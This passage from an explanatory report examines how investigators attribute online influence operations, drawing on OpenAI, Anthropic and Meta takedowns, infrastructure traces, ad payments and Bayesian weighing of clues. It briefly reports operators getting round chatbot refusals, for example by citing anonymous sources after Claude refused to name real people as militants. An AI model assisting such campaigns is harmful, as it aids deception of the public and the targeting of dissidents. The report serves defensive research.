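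Even a thorough search can fail to find a match, as it did for the seventh tweet. Perhaps nobody posted it, or someone deleted it, rewrote it or used it somewhere that OpenAI could not search. When an operator edits the text, as in the articles with the missing dashes, the investigator has to judge whether two passages are similar enough, which makes the match less certain.

Anthropic found simpler matches when it removed four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, and a Telegram post with about 2,000 views from a Moldovan channel in the Sputnik network were both identical to text Claude had written. Headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's versions. These outlets publish under their own names, so a match immediately identifies the publisher. Anthropic could not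 determine how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

Matched posts can lead to accounts that never used the provider's model. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, some X accounts posted text from ChatGPT, and others kept reposting and interacting with them while falsely claiming that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those claims. But accounts from both groups once quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours, and all the accounts that quoted it were new, had few or no followers, and looked fake. OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to one network. The investigation of the International Burke Institute, the fabricated think tank, also began with a modest number of generated posts. One user had also asked ChatGPT for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels and for regular summaries in Russian of their activity,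 which gave OpenAI another part of the operation to look at.

### Reports to the boss

Providers have seen many office documents, including the posting quota in Trolling Stone. Staff also ask chatbots to polish plans, proposals and progress reports, even when the operation writes its propaganda some other way.

The best example is the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI banned in early 2026. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints from supposed foreign residents, and attempts to stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign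 and asked ChatGPT to improve the wording.

According to the report, the operation had launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October. Many included cartoons on the plan's themes. This is strong evidence because the hashtag was rare and the user had described the campaign to ChatGPT before the posts appeared. OpenAI could not have found the posts by searching for its own output, because its models had not written them.

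One X account connected the campaign to earlier ones. In November it used the hashtag against Takaichi. Its only previous activity was replies in January 2025 that insulted a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports also named both as targets.

The user called this work "cyber special operations", and OpenAI compared other claims in the reports with what it could find in public.

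| What the user's reports claimed | What OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| The team built a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | The same phrase in the logo of a website that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation |
| Operators spread fake obituaries and gravestone photographs of a living dissident | A 2023 news report describing exactly this, and an X account that posed as his funeral committee |
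| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts imitating one dissident, all created on the same day |
| Thousands of false complaints led X to restrict a dissident's account | The account was restricted, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints |
| Operators posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States | No outside confirmation |

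OpenAI's confidence in these claims should differ from row to row. The phrase in the logo is specific and unlikely to be a coincidence. An account could be restricted for many reasons, and an employee who noticed the restriction might have taken credit for it.

Fish Food's documents were more commercial. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, such as running social media accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently for an African country. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these proposals. They are good evidence of what Rybar's people hoped to sell, but not evidence that anyone bought it.

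### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers two operations that hid behind invented organisations or journalists. In the first, "Dark Clark", people apparently working from Russia targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material, although they created some fake leaked documents and audio scripts.

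The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators seem to have controlled it through a persona named Mia Clark. Under that name they hired, paid and directed researchers in Latin America. The centre published more than 60 articles, and much of this material appeared to be original research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

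Most of the methods in the earlier sections would have missed this centre. Its researchers were real people who wrote their own articles, so a text detector would have found no machine-written text. A journalist who tracked down one of them could have learned only that a Mia Clark paid the salary. OpenAI could see more because the operators told ChatGPT, in Russian, that they controlled the centre.

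The operators also claimed in the reports that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for massacres. Some schools supposedly complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated Dark Clark as Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

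OpenAI could not settle whether Dark Clark belonged to Politology. Lautman reports that the operators claimed credit for acts that others had attributed to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. If these claims were true, Dark Clark was probably part of Politology or worked closely with it. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they may have been claiming Politology's work as their own. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which fits either explanation, because employees may want to know what the press has found out about them and outsiders may be curious about a competitor.

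### Bogus Bylines

The second operation invented seven journalists and offered their work to small and medium-sized news sites. Its users appeared to be in Iran and mostly prompted in Persian. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles, many about the conflict between Iran and the United States, and to write emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. A small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", as Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*.

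The same users generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Their internal reports made the comments look much more successful because, as Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* ("Invented Journalists", 2026) explains, they measured success by the views of the posts under which the operation commented. A report could record a million views for a comment that nobody read if the post had a million views. OpenAI rated the articles as Category Four and the comments as only Category Two.

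OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not name the firm or a client. The misleading statistics fit that view because a contractor has an obvious reason to inflate them, but government staff might also inflate them to impress their superiors.

### How far to trust an operator's claims

These examples suggest trusting some parts of an internal report more than others. Claims of success are the least reliable, because the writer benefits from them. OpenAI warned that the Dark Clark operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Similarly, the Turkish company that ran fake accounts for Malaysian politics had dashboards showing millions of views and likes, but the company's own software had produced the figures, and Anthropic could not verify them.

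Unflattering claims deserve more weight because employees have little reason to invent failures. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. The user also admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days. These figures agree with the tiny audiences that OpenAI saw. The most views it recorded for a cartoon on Pixiv was 108.

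When a user exaggerates results in a report to a superior, the provider can still learn that the user has a superior, and the choice of statistic suggests what the superior wants to hear. But the provider usually sees only the draft, so it may not know whether the user sent the report, who received it or whether the recipient believed it.

### What a provider misses

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI knows this only because the user came back to have a report on it edited. Otherwise the company would have seen only a request for a plan and a refusal, and might reasonably have counted the campaign as prevented. Claude's refusals have also led operators to change their approach. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused,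 the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

Banning an account can have a similarly uncertain effect. By August 2026, OpenAI had banned all the accounts in Bogus Bylines, yet the latest article it found under one of the invented names appeared in October. An editor may have held a submission for two months before publishing it, or the operators may have carried on with another model or without one.

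Open-weight models leave the largest gap in what suppliers can see, because people can run them on their own machines. The local models in the Chinese user's reports included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba would have a record of the prompts. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or the use of local models. Its information about the operation came from one ChatGPT account, which the user had used to edit documents about this secret work.

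Providers' published cases are therefore a skewed sample, as Meta's are. They leave out operators who use only local models, and probably include too many who are careless or need unusually good English.

### Tips between companies

Operators who use several companies' services leave part of the evidence with each, and *No Bell* shows how the parts fit together. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that started the investigation. OpenAI's logs contained the articles and the manager's instructions in Russian, while Facebook's public records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine administered some of the Pages. One Page about Kenya, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", so the operation had probably bought it from someone who built it for another purpose. Meta banned the Pages. Google presumably had some evidence too, because the user also worked with Gemini.

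Other evidence was open to anyone. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An outside researcher could have made the same checks, but would have had to suspect Godsin first.

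The Kenyan operation that produced tweets in batches of 50 was discovered in a similar way. OpenAI noticed what Anthropic calls "recidivist activity" on its platform, which suggests that a user it had banned had returned. OpenAI told Anthropic, whose investigators then found an account doing the same kind of work with Claude. A ban by one company may send an operator to another.

Public reports can provide leads, as private tips do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how Anthropic's account of an influence operation let OpenAI link that operation to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. One of the invented journalists in Bogus Bylines, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March 2026. Companies also share leads on fraud, and one from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's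 *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Nimmo argues that operators who adopted AI to hide their language mistakes did not consider that using a model would also bring them to the attention of another team of investigators. That is true of hosted models, but it depends on the companies sharing information, and a tip helps only if the second company also has the operator as a customer.

A tip also affects how much weight the second finding deserves. Pamment and Smith found that a research group that confirms a platform's attribution may only be repeating it. Anthropic's finding in the Kenyan case is stronger evidence than that because it rests on a separate set of logs. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, so the two companies' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if each had found the operation independently.

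### What outsiders can check

Readers of a takedown report can see when a post that the company matched to its model's output appeared and which account posted it, if the post still exists. They cannot see the prompt, the output or when the model produced it. OpenAI published images of the six tweets in Fish Food, but nobody outside the company can confirm that a single prompt produced them.

Outsiders also cannot tell how many searches failed. OpenAI said it had found exact matches for "many" of the comments in Fish Food, without saying how many it had searched for. If it found 90 out of 100, the user was supplying the accounts regularly, but if it found 20 out of 1,000, most of the output went unused or somewhere else.

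Companies have good reasons to keep the logs private, because they contain customers' conversations and operators would learn what investigators look for if they were published in full. But the companies also have their own interests. OpenAI was the target of the false claims about stolen data in the "Tech and Tariffs" case, and it has a commercial stake in the argument over data centres. This is not evidence that its findings are wrong, and it pointed out that neither campaign had reached much of an audience. Still, outsiders who suspect bias cannot check the logs to test that suspicion.

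Independent documents help where they exist. Anyone can compare the invoices that INPACT found, for example, with the companies' accounts of Politology. Published indicators, such as the deployment identifier in the LKM Company case, also help because other companies can check them against their own data.

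## From the accounts to the operator and the paying client

Investigators who cannot read an operator's prompts try to trace the people behind a cluster of accounts through things that someone had to rent, buy or log in from. A website needs a domain name and a server, an advert needs a payment, and an account needs a device and an internet connection. Any of these may lead to a supplier or a person, and so to the operator. Finding the sponsor usually takes documents or someone willing to talk.

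### Servers and domains

The Russian campaign Doppelganger copies the websites of real news outlets and fills the copies with invented articles. In October 2026, more than 50 fake personas on X posted about Israel, American politics and France in bursts timed to the second, and over 1,000 other accounts pushed those posts into busy conversations. Many of the posts linked to copies of the Israeli news site Walla! and the French titles Le Parisien and Le Point. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), an analysis by a commercial firm, reports that someone registered the domains for the two French copies seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025 and the domain for the Walla! copy 90 minutes later.

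If two strangers had each registered a domain imitating a French newspaper at a random moment in 2025, the chance that they did so within seven seconds of each other would be about one in 2.3 million (14 seconds divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year). Even among 1,000 such strangers, we would expect only about 0.2 pairs to be that close. So one party almost certainly registered both domains, though that party could have been a reseller buying in bulk for several customers.

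The route from the posts to the copies is further evidence. A reader who clicked a link passed through one of 16 throwaway domains, then a page that hides the real destination from unwanted visitors, then a redirect server. All 16 domains led through the same page and server.

Evidence of this kind is useful for linking websites to each other but rarely enough to identify their owner. Hosting companies rent to customers all over the world, who can give false names. Investigators therefore compare new infrastructure with infrastructure whose owner they already know. US authorities seized more than thirty Doppelganger domains in September 2024. A month later, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve new sites connected to the seized domains.

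Alethea made a similar comparison and concluded with high confidence that the October accounts were Doppelganger's. The amplification technique, the redirect chain, the choice of outlets to copy and the bulk registration all matched earlier waves. These are mostly similarities in method, and Alethea points out that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, redirects and cloned sites. Any one match could come from another customer of the same vendor, but all four together are harder to explain that way. Alethea relied on earlier US government findings to name the operator and sponsor. Its analysis is therefore evidence that the same operation had returned, but it adds little evidence about who ordered it.

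### Devices, network addresses and bought accounts

The platform can see which devices and internet addresses an account uses. In the port-town example, someone also used one of the four shared phones to log in to an employee's personal account, which is about the most direct link to an operator that a platform can get.

Many operators now try to avoid this by using proxies, intermediate servers that pass on traffic so that the platform records the proxy's address. Meta describes an Iranian network whose fake American activists and students connected only through addresses in the United States and Canada. A second Iranian network used clean devices to limit overlaps, and a third gave each of its brands separate staff and devices. Meta still traced all three to people in Iran, but did not say how.

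One possible reason is that concealment has to work every time. If one login in a thousand bypasses the proxy, an operation that logs in 2,000 times has an 86% chance of exposing its real address at least once. A single stray address is weak evidence, because it might belong to a hotel or another proxy.

If an operator buys accounts from a farm, the devices that created them lead to the seller. Recent logins are then much more informative about the buyer than old ones, unless the seller also runs the accounts for the buyer.

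Even when investigators identify individuals, they may not learn whom those people work for. Meta traced one network, active in Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa, to Russian individuals. Some of them had been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, but it closed in 2023, so those ties don't establish who employs them now.

### Advertising payments

A platform that sells an advert knows which card or account paid for it. Meta does not usually publish the payer's name, but publishes total spending and the main currencies used. The following networks all had links to Russia.

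| Target of the network | Advertising spend | Main currencies | Whom Meta found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (2025) | $107,300 | US dollars, rand, naira | Local freelancers, likely working for people in Russia |
| Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East, Africa (2026) | $27,600 | US dollars | Russian individuals |
| France and francophone Africa (2026) | $21,400 | US dollars | Freelancers, likely working for Russians |
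| Western countries, through the Burke Institute (2026) | $6,400 | US dollars, euros, Guatemalan quetzales | People in Russia |
| Poland (2025) | $1,800 | Zlotys, US dollars | Links to Belarus and Russia |
| Hungary (2026) | $1,400 | US dollars | Individuals in Russia |

The rouble is not among the main currencies for any of them, which is unsurprising because Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in 2022 and cards issued in Russia mostly stopped working abroad. Dollars are so common in online advertising that they reveal almost nothing. Quetzales are more distinctive and indicate a Guatemalan payment method, but its user could have been elsewhere. Nothing else Meta published about the Burke Institute pointed to Guatemala.

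The name on a card is strong evidence of who paid the platform, but that may not be the person who paid for the campaign. A freelancer, for example, can buy adverts with her own card and claim the money back. The platform's records identify only the card, so tracing the money to its source requires information from a bank, a court or a leak.

### Where a profile appears to be

Facebook shows the countries from which people manage some Pages, so outsiders could see that several of Trolling Stone's "Argentine" news Pages had administrators outside Argentina. Since November 2025, X has also shown a country or region on profiles, inferred from the account's IP addresses. Profiles may also name the country of the app store through which the user connected.

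Some of X's labels were wrong from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that the profile of Hank Green, an American YouTuber, gave his location as Japan. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product blamed an older location database and said that some old accounts showed the wrong creation country because their owners had signed up through VPNs. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) describes three NBC journalists whose labels named places they had recently visited. It also describes an account that the Israeli government denounced as a fake Gazan, apparently because its label mentioned the United Kingdom's app store. The owner posted a video of himself in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to study in London.

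Even a correct location label is weak evidence of motive. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be American. X placed half of them outside the United States. Before the labels appeared, those accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and shared more scams and misleading content than the other half, but they did not lean further left or right, so many were probably trying to make money.

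Some of the mismatches were probably innocent. After X introduced the labels, accounts that it placed in Africa posted 29% less and those in Asia 24% less, while those in Europe showed no significant change. Chuai and colleagues suggest that Americans who have really moved abroad are more common in Europe, and such people have no reason to post less. They advise platforms to weigh a mismatch in context as a sign of risk, not to treat it as grounds for action against an account.

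The labels are most useful for accounts that are already under suspicion. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran's government ran a group of supposed Britons posting about Scottish independence. One of the accounts turned out to have connected through an Iranian Android app. But operators can produce misleading labels. Most of the amplifying accounts in Doppelganger's October wave had labels that pointed to Turkey, but Alethea found no other link to Turkish actors, and the campaign attacked Turkey.

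### How the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog were named

Meta publicly attributed Doppelganger to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company, in 2022. That attribution identified an operator.

The public case for a sponsor came two years later, in September 2024, when the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains and published an FBI affidavit. The affidavit alleged that the companies SDA and Structura and an organisation called ANO Dialog worked under the direction and control of the Russian Presidential Administration, and it named Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official there. ANO Dialog is a state-linked non-profit that Moscow's city government founded in 2019.

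The FBI could go further than Meta because it had evidence from inside the operation. Alethea reported at the time that the affidavit detailed internal documents as well as domains and online accounts. An affidavit is sworn, so it carries more weight than a press release. But seizing property requires only probable cause, and no trial has tested these allegations.

Hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and SDA staff provides more evidence about the sponsor. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, draws on this correspondence and describes a team that the administration set up in 2022 under Kiriyenko and the PR specialist Ilya Gambashidze. SDA kept a folder of press coverage of "the Doppelgänger group" intended for the administration, so it very probably regarded the administration as its client.

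The folder is weaker evidence of what SDA did. It included American politicians' reposts of an invented story about a yacht belonging to Ukraine's president. The Insider treats the story as Doppelganger's work, but the English version appeared on a fake news site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine living in Russia. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, uses Dougan's hacked messages to portray him as a go-between for the GRU, Russian military intelligence. SDA may have planted the story with his help, but it could also have claimed someone else's success, as the operators of Dark Clark sometimes did.

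Meta's platform data, the FBI's documents and The Insider's hacked archive come from different sources and all point to SDA, which is unusually good evidence. The agreement would be even more convincing if the hacked messages had appeared before the affidavit, because anyone forging an archive after September 2024 could have made it match. The best test of whether the messages are genuine would be details that were unpublished at the time of the hack and that investigators later confirmed.

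### Doppelganger in 2026

Doppelganger paused in early 2026, turned to Hungary, and in late May went back to targeting France and Germany on Meta's platforms, but no longer targeted Israel there. Five months later it was running accounts on X that posed as Israelis. Someone who looked only at Facebook might have wrongly concluded that Russia had lost interest in Israel.

Meta also found smaller campaigns that differed from the original. One, which it linked to SDA, used ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts to promote invented news brands aimed at the European Union and Ukraine. Like Doppelganger's earlier adverts, its adverts sent readers through complex redirects and used geofencing, which shows a page only to visitors from chosen places.

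According to Meta, ANO Dialog ran two others. One supported the party of a Russian-Armenian billionaire before Armenia's election in June, partly by addressing Armenians in Germany, France and the United States. The other, which it ran with a Russian PR firm, targeted Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries. It combined propaganda with opinion polls with leading questions, then advertised the answers as statistics.

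Meta points out that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar redirects. The shared contractor is the more specific overlap. We would expect it if the same officials directed both networks, but suppliers have many customers. If the port town's marketing firm and a rival firm hired the same web designer, nobody would conclude that the two firms had the same client. Similar redirects are weaker evidence, because the technique can be bought. A shared redirect server would be better evidence, although a contractor could run one for two customers too.

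In this case the overlaps mainly support a connection that the Justice Department had already alleged using other evidence. Without the affidavit, they would justify little more than investigating the two organisations together.

### Documents that name officials

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the most specific link to a sponsor was the master file behind the agent persona "Deadshot". The file listed officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Anthropic attributed the operation to them with high confidence. The operator hid this connection in public, using about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss charity. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under a rule that neither speech could mention the UAE. An internal document called the network's apparent independence its "greatest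 strategic asset". But the model needed information about the purpose of the work to do it well, so the master file included the UAE connection.

A list of recipients can still mislead, because an ambitious contractor might name officials who had never heard of him. Anthropic also found that the same person had funded the social media network, which makes a speculative pitch less likely. It did not publicly explain how it ruled out such a pitch, and it could not confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences.

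In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents set out a system that would collect people's posts, build a profile of each person and use AI personas to send them tailored messages. The documents also included information about members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

Like Rybar's proposals to clients, the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of anyone using it. The case would be much stronger if investigators found accounts that behaved as the documents described, which OpenAI did for the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

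### When old attributions change

Investigators sometimes name an operator long after they remove its accounts. In 2018 Meta took down Liberty Front Press, an Iranian network that had posed as news outlets and civil-society groups since 2013. Similar campaigns followed, and the research group Citizen Lab named the activity "Endless Mayfly". In December 2025 Meta attributed all the campaigns, from Liberty Front Press to websites aimed at the 2024 US election, to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM). The US government has sanctioned IUVM for being owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

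The websites had relied for years on one small Iranian hosting provider and a limited set of addresses. In early 2024 many of them moved to new addresses at the same moment, apparently to escape tracking, revealing which sites belonged together. The newer sites also shared plugins, a footer style and recycled analytics tags, which are code that reports on a site's visitors. Meta searched the web for this combination and found it extremely rare. The search led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of Liberty Front Press nearly ten years earlier.

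A web designer can work for many clients, so his involvement does not by itself prove that the same organisation was behind the 2018 and 2024 campaigns. But the operation also reused personas in campaigns years apart, and Iranian state media often featured its websites, which makes a single organisation more likely. Meta published much more of its evidence for linking the campaigns to one another than for linking them to IUVM, so outsiders can check the first link better than the second.

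The revision left in place the 2018 finding that the network was Iranian and made it more specific. The revision was possible only because Meta had kept records of a network it had removed years earlier.

### Freelancers who may not know the client

Some operators now put another layer of people between themselves and the accounts. Meta traced the 2026 network aimed at France and seven African countries to freelancers in France and Spain, and judged that they were "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals". The network promoted military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel, and used the same advertising images as known Russian operations that were running at the time. The shared images suggest that the material had a common source, but Meta published nothing that shows who paid the freelancers.

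Meta found that Russian operations in Africa were increasingly hiring local social media managers, some of whom advertised on the freelance site Upwork. One such network had 70 Pages and about 621,000 followers. The managers worked separately but ran the same adverts, often within two days, and disguised sensitive words in the same way, for example by writing "4ng0la". Presumably someone sent them instructions through a service that Meta does not run. In most cases Meta saw no sign that the freelancers knew about the Russian backing.

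This arrangement weakens almost every kind of evidence above. A social media manager in Mali has a genuine account, a local phone and a Malian address, so all her location data are correct but don't point to Moscow. If the platform removes her, the operator hires somebody else. Even if she confessed fully, she might know only a false name for the person who paid her.

People who appear in an operation's material may know just as little. DisinfoWatch's *14 Canadians Interviewed for Russia’s Doppelgänger Propaganda Network* (2026) describes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, which found that Doppelganger had used Western academics, influencers and political figures, some knowingly and others not. An interview with Doppelganger is therefore not evidence that the guest worked for Russia.

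### Why the seller is easier to name than the buyer

In influence-for-hire, the seller provides the devices, servers, cards and staff, so tracing any of them leads to the seller rather than the client. Anthropic notes that this gives clients plausible deniability, which is presumably part of what they pay for.

A seller also reuses equipment for different customers. Suppose the marketing firm uses its four phones for both the campaign against the container terminal and another that praises a chain of hotels. Investigators can use the phones to tie both campaigns to the firm, but not to tell which client ordered which campaign, or whether one client ordered both. Better methods of linking accounts through infrastructure therefore reveal more about the seller but don't help investigators tell the buyers apart.

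When only the seller is known, investigators have to infer the client from the content, which is risky. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic could name the seller, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. One user requested a million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The prime minister benefited, but the request could have come from a supporter or from a salesman preparing a demonstration. BBS was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. It is similarly unclear who paid for LKM Company's articles favouring the Congolese government.

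### Skill as a clue to the sponsor

Fluent articles and convincing videos used to be a sign of a state sponsor, because states could more easily pay for the staff. Cheap AI tools can make that sign much weaker, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of state-run operations used to reach a certain standard of writing and video, but only 5% of commercial ones did. An investigator who initially saw a 20% chance that a state ran a network would have raised it to 71% after seeing work of that standard. If AI now lets 60% of state-run operations and 40% of commercial ones reach the standard, the same work raises the chance only to 27%.

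The real percentages are unknown, but the ability to make AI-generated video seems to be spreading. Meta found such video in both state-linked and commercial operations in 2026 and saw this as a sign of that spread.

Evidence that depends on a state's powers should hold up better than evidence of skill. Anthropic banned an operator who tried to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed groups, and who also planned a bot campaign against Uyghur journalists. The operator picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic noted that nobody could use those relatives as leverage without help from China's domestic security services, and a better language model would not change that. The operator's priorities also matched those of Chinese state security. Even so, Anthropic had only low confidence in its judgement that the operator was a contractor for state security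 and not part of the service itself.

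## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Few of the clues in the cases above could identify a sponsor on their own, so investigators have to combine them. The result depends on how plausible the attribution was before anyone found the clues and on whether the clues are independent, but takedown reports seldom discuss either.

### Combining clues

Bayes' rule describes how a clue should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and a clue E,

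odds of H after the clue = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of finding the clue if H is true. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A clue that is just as likely when the claim is false has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

In the port-town example, suppose investigators start with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a particular foreign state hired the marketing firm. They then learn that the firm bought several hundred extra accounts to like its posts from a reseller that had supplied that state's earlier campaigns. They judge this ten times likelier if the state is the sponsor than if it is not, so the odds become 10 to 9, or 53%. They also find that the extra accounts connect through the same proxies as accounts in the earlier campaigns. If this clue is also ten times likelier and is independent of the first, the odds become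 100 to 9, or 92%.

But the reseller may supply the proxies with the accounts. If so, anyone who bought from it would have those proxies, and the second clue adds no evidence beyond the first. The correct ratio for a second clue is P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H), which takes the first clue as already known. Here the ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 53%.

| Starting chance | Clues | Final chance |
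| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | One clue, ten times likelier if the state is the sponsor | 53% |
| 10% | Two such clues from the same source | 53% |
| 10% | Two such clues, but the second is only twice as likely once the first is known | 69% |
| 10% | Two independent clues | 92% |
| 1% | Two independent clues | 50% |

The last row shows how much the starting chance matters, and investigators have no neutral way to choose it. They could base it on past cases, in which Russia appears more often than any other country, but assigning doubtful cases to Russia for that reason would add Russian cases to the record and raise the next starting chance further. Palmertz, in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, warns of confirmation bias when analysts already expect interference, and of "overattribution", or drawing strong conclusions from weak signals. He also describes the opposite mistake,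 "linkage blindness", in which analysts fail to connect related incidents.

Adding more clues helps little if each is weak. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) examined fondfbr.ru, the website of a Russian foundation that researchers connect to Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. They noted that the site had a registrant listed as "Private Person", a Russian registrar, a server address shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates renewed about every 90 days. They acknowledge that each feature can be innocent but argue that the combination, together with the known association with Prigozhin's network, raises confidence.

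The four technical features probably raise the chance that the site is part of an influence operation only slightly. Free certificates and shared servers are normal for small websites, and most Russian foundations would presumably use a Russian registrar. If each feature were 1.2 times as likely on a site in an influence operation as on other sites, and all four were independent, together they would raise a 10% chance to 19%. The association with Prigozhin is much stronger evidence than all four together.

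### When unrelated clients look alike

A shared supplier can make separate operations look connected. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), found one network of accounts on X that boosted both the pro-Russian Operation Overload and the pro-Chinese Spamouflage. Hardly any other outside accounts boosted either operation. The EEAS thought the network was more likely to be for hire, working from lists of posts that its customers supplied, than to be a sign of a common sponsor. An investigator who assumed a common sponsor might have concluded that Moscow and Beijing were running a joint campaign.

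Language models create the same problem in the text. Suppose the campaign against the terminal and an election campaign on another continent both publish articles with the same structure, number of links and odd sign-off. A single prompt template would explain all three similarities, so they should count as one clue. The template might belong to one firm with two clients, or to two firms whose staff took the same course. The clue is therefore evidence about who wrote the template rather than who paid for the articles.

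To avoid counting the same clue twice, investigators can ask whether, given what they already knew, they would have expected the new clue no matter who the client was. The evidence against Doppelganger's operator passes this test, because no shared template or reseller could have produced Meta's data, the FBI's documents and the hacked archive.

### Frameworks for sorting evidence

Several published frameworks help analysts see which kinds of evidence they have and which they lack. Pamment and Smith proposed the most influential one for influence operations. It distinguishes three types of evidence and three sources:

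| Source | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open sources | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Patterns of posting, sharing and following | Themes, language, political background, who benefits |
| Company data | Records from the platform's own systems | The same, with more extensive data | The same, plus suspected links to earlier takedowns |
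| Secret intelligence | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant | The same, plus intercepts and informants | The same, plus classified political assessments |

They also assess each source for legal and ethical concerns, such as the risk of a libel suit or harm to the researcher. These concerns can affect whether an investigator publishes an attribution and how the investigator words it, but not whether it is true.

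The framework shows how much outsiders depend on context. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 95% analysed political background or narratives, while only 20% searched for links between web domains. Contextual evidence is also the easiest to misread, since an operator can write posts to suit another country's interests.

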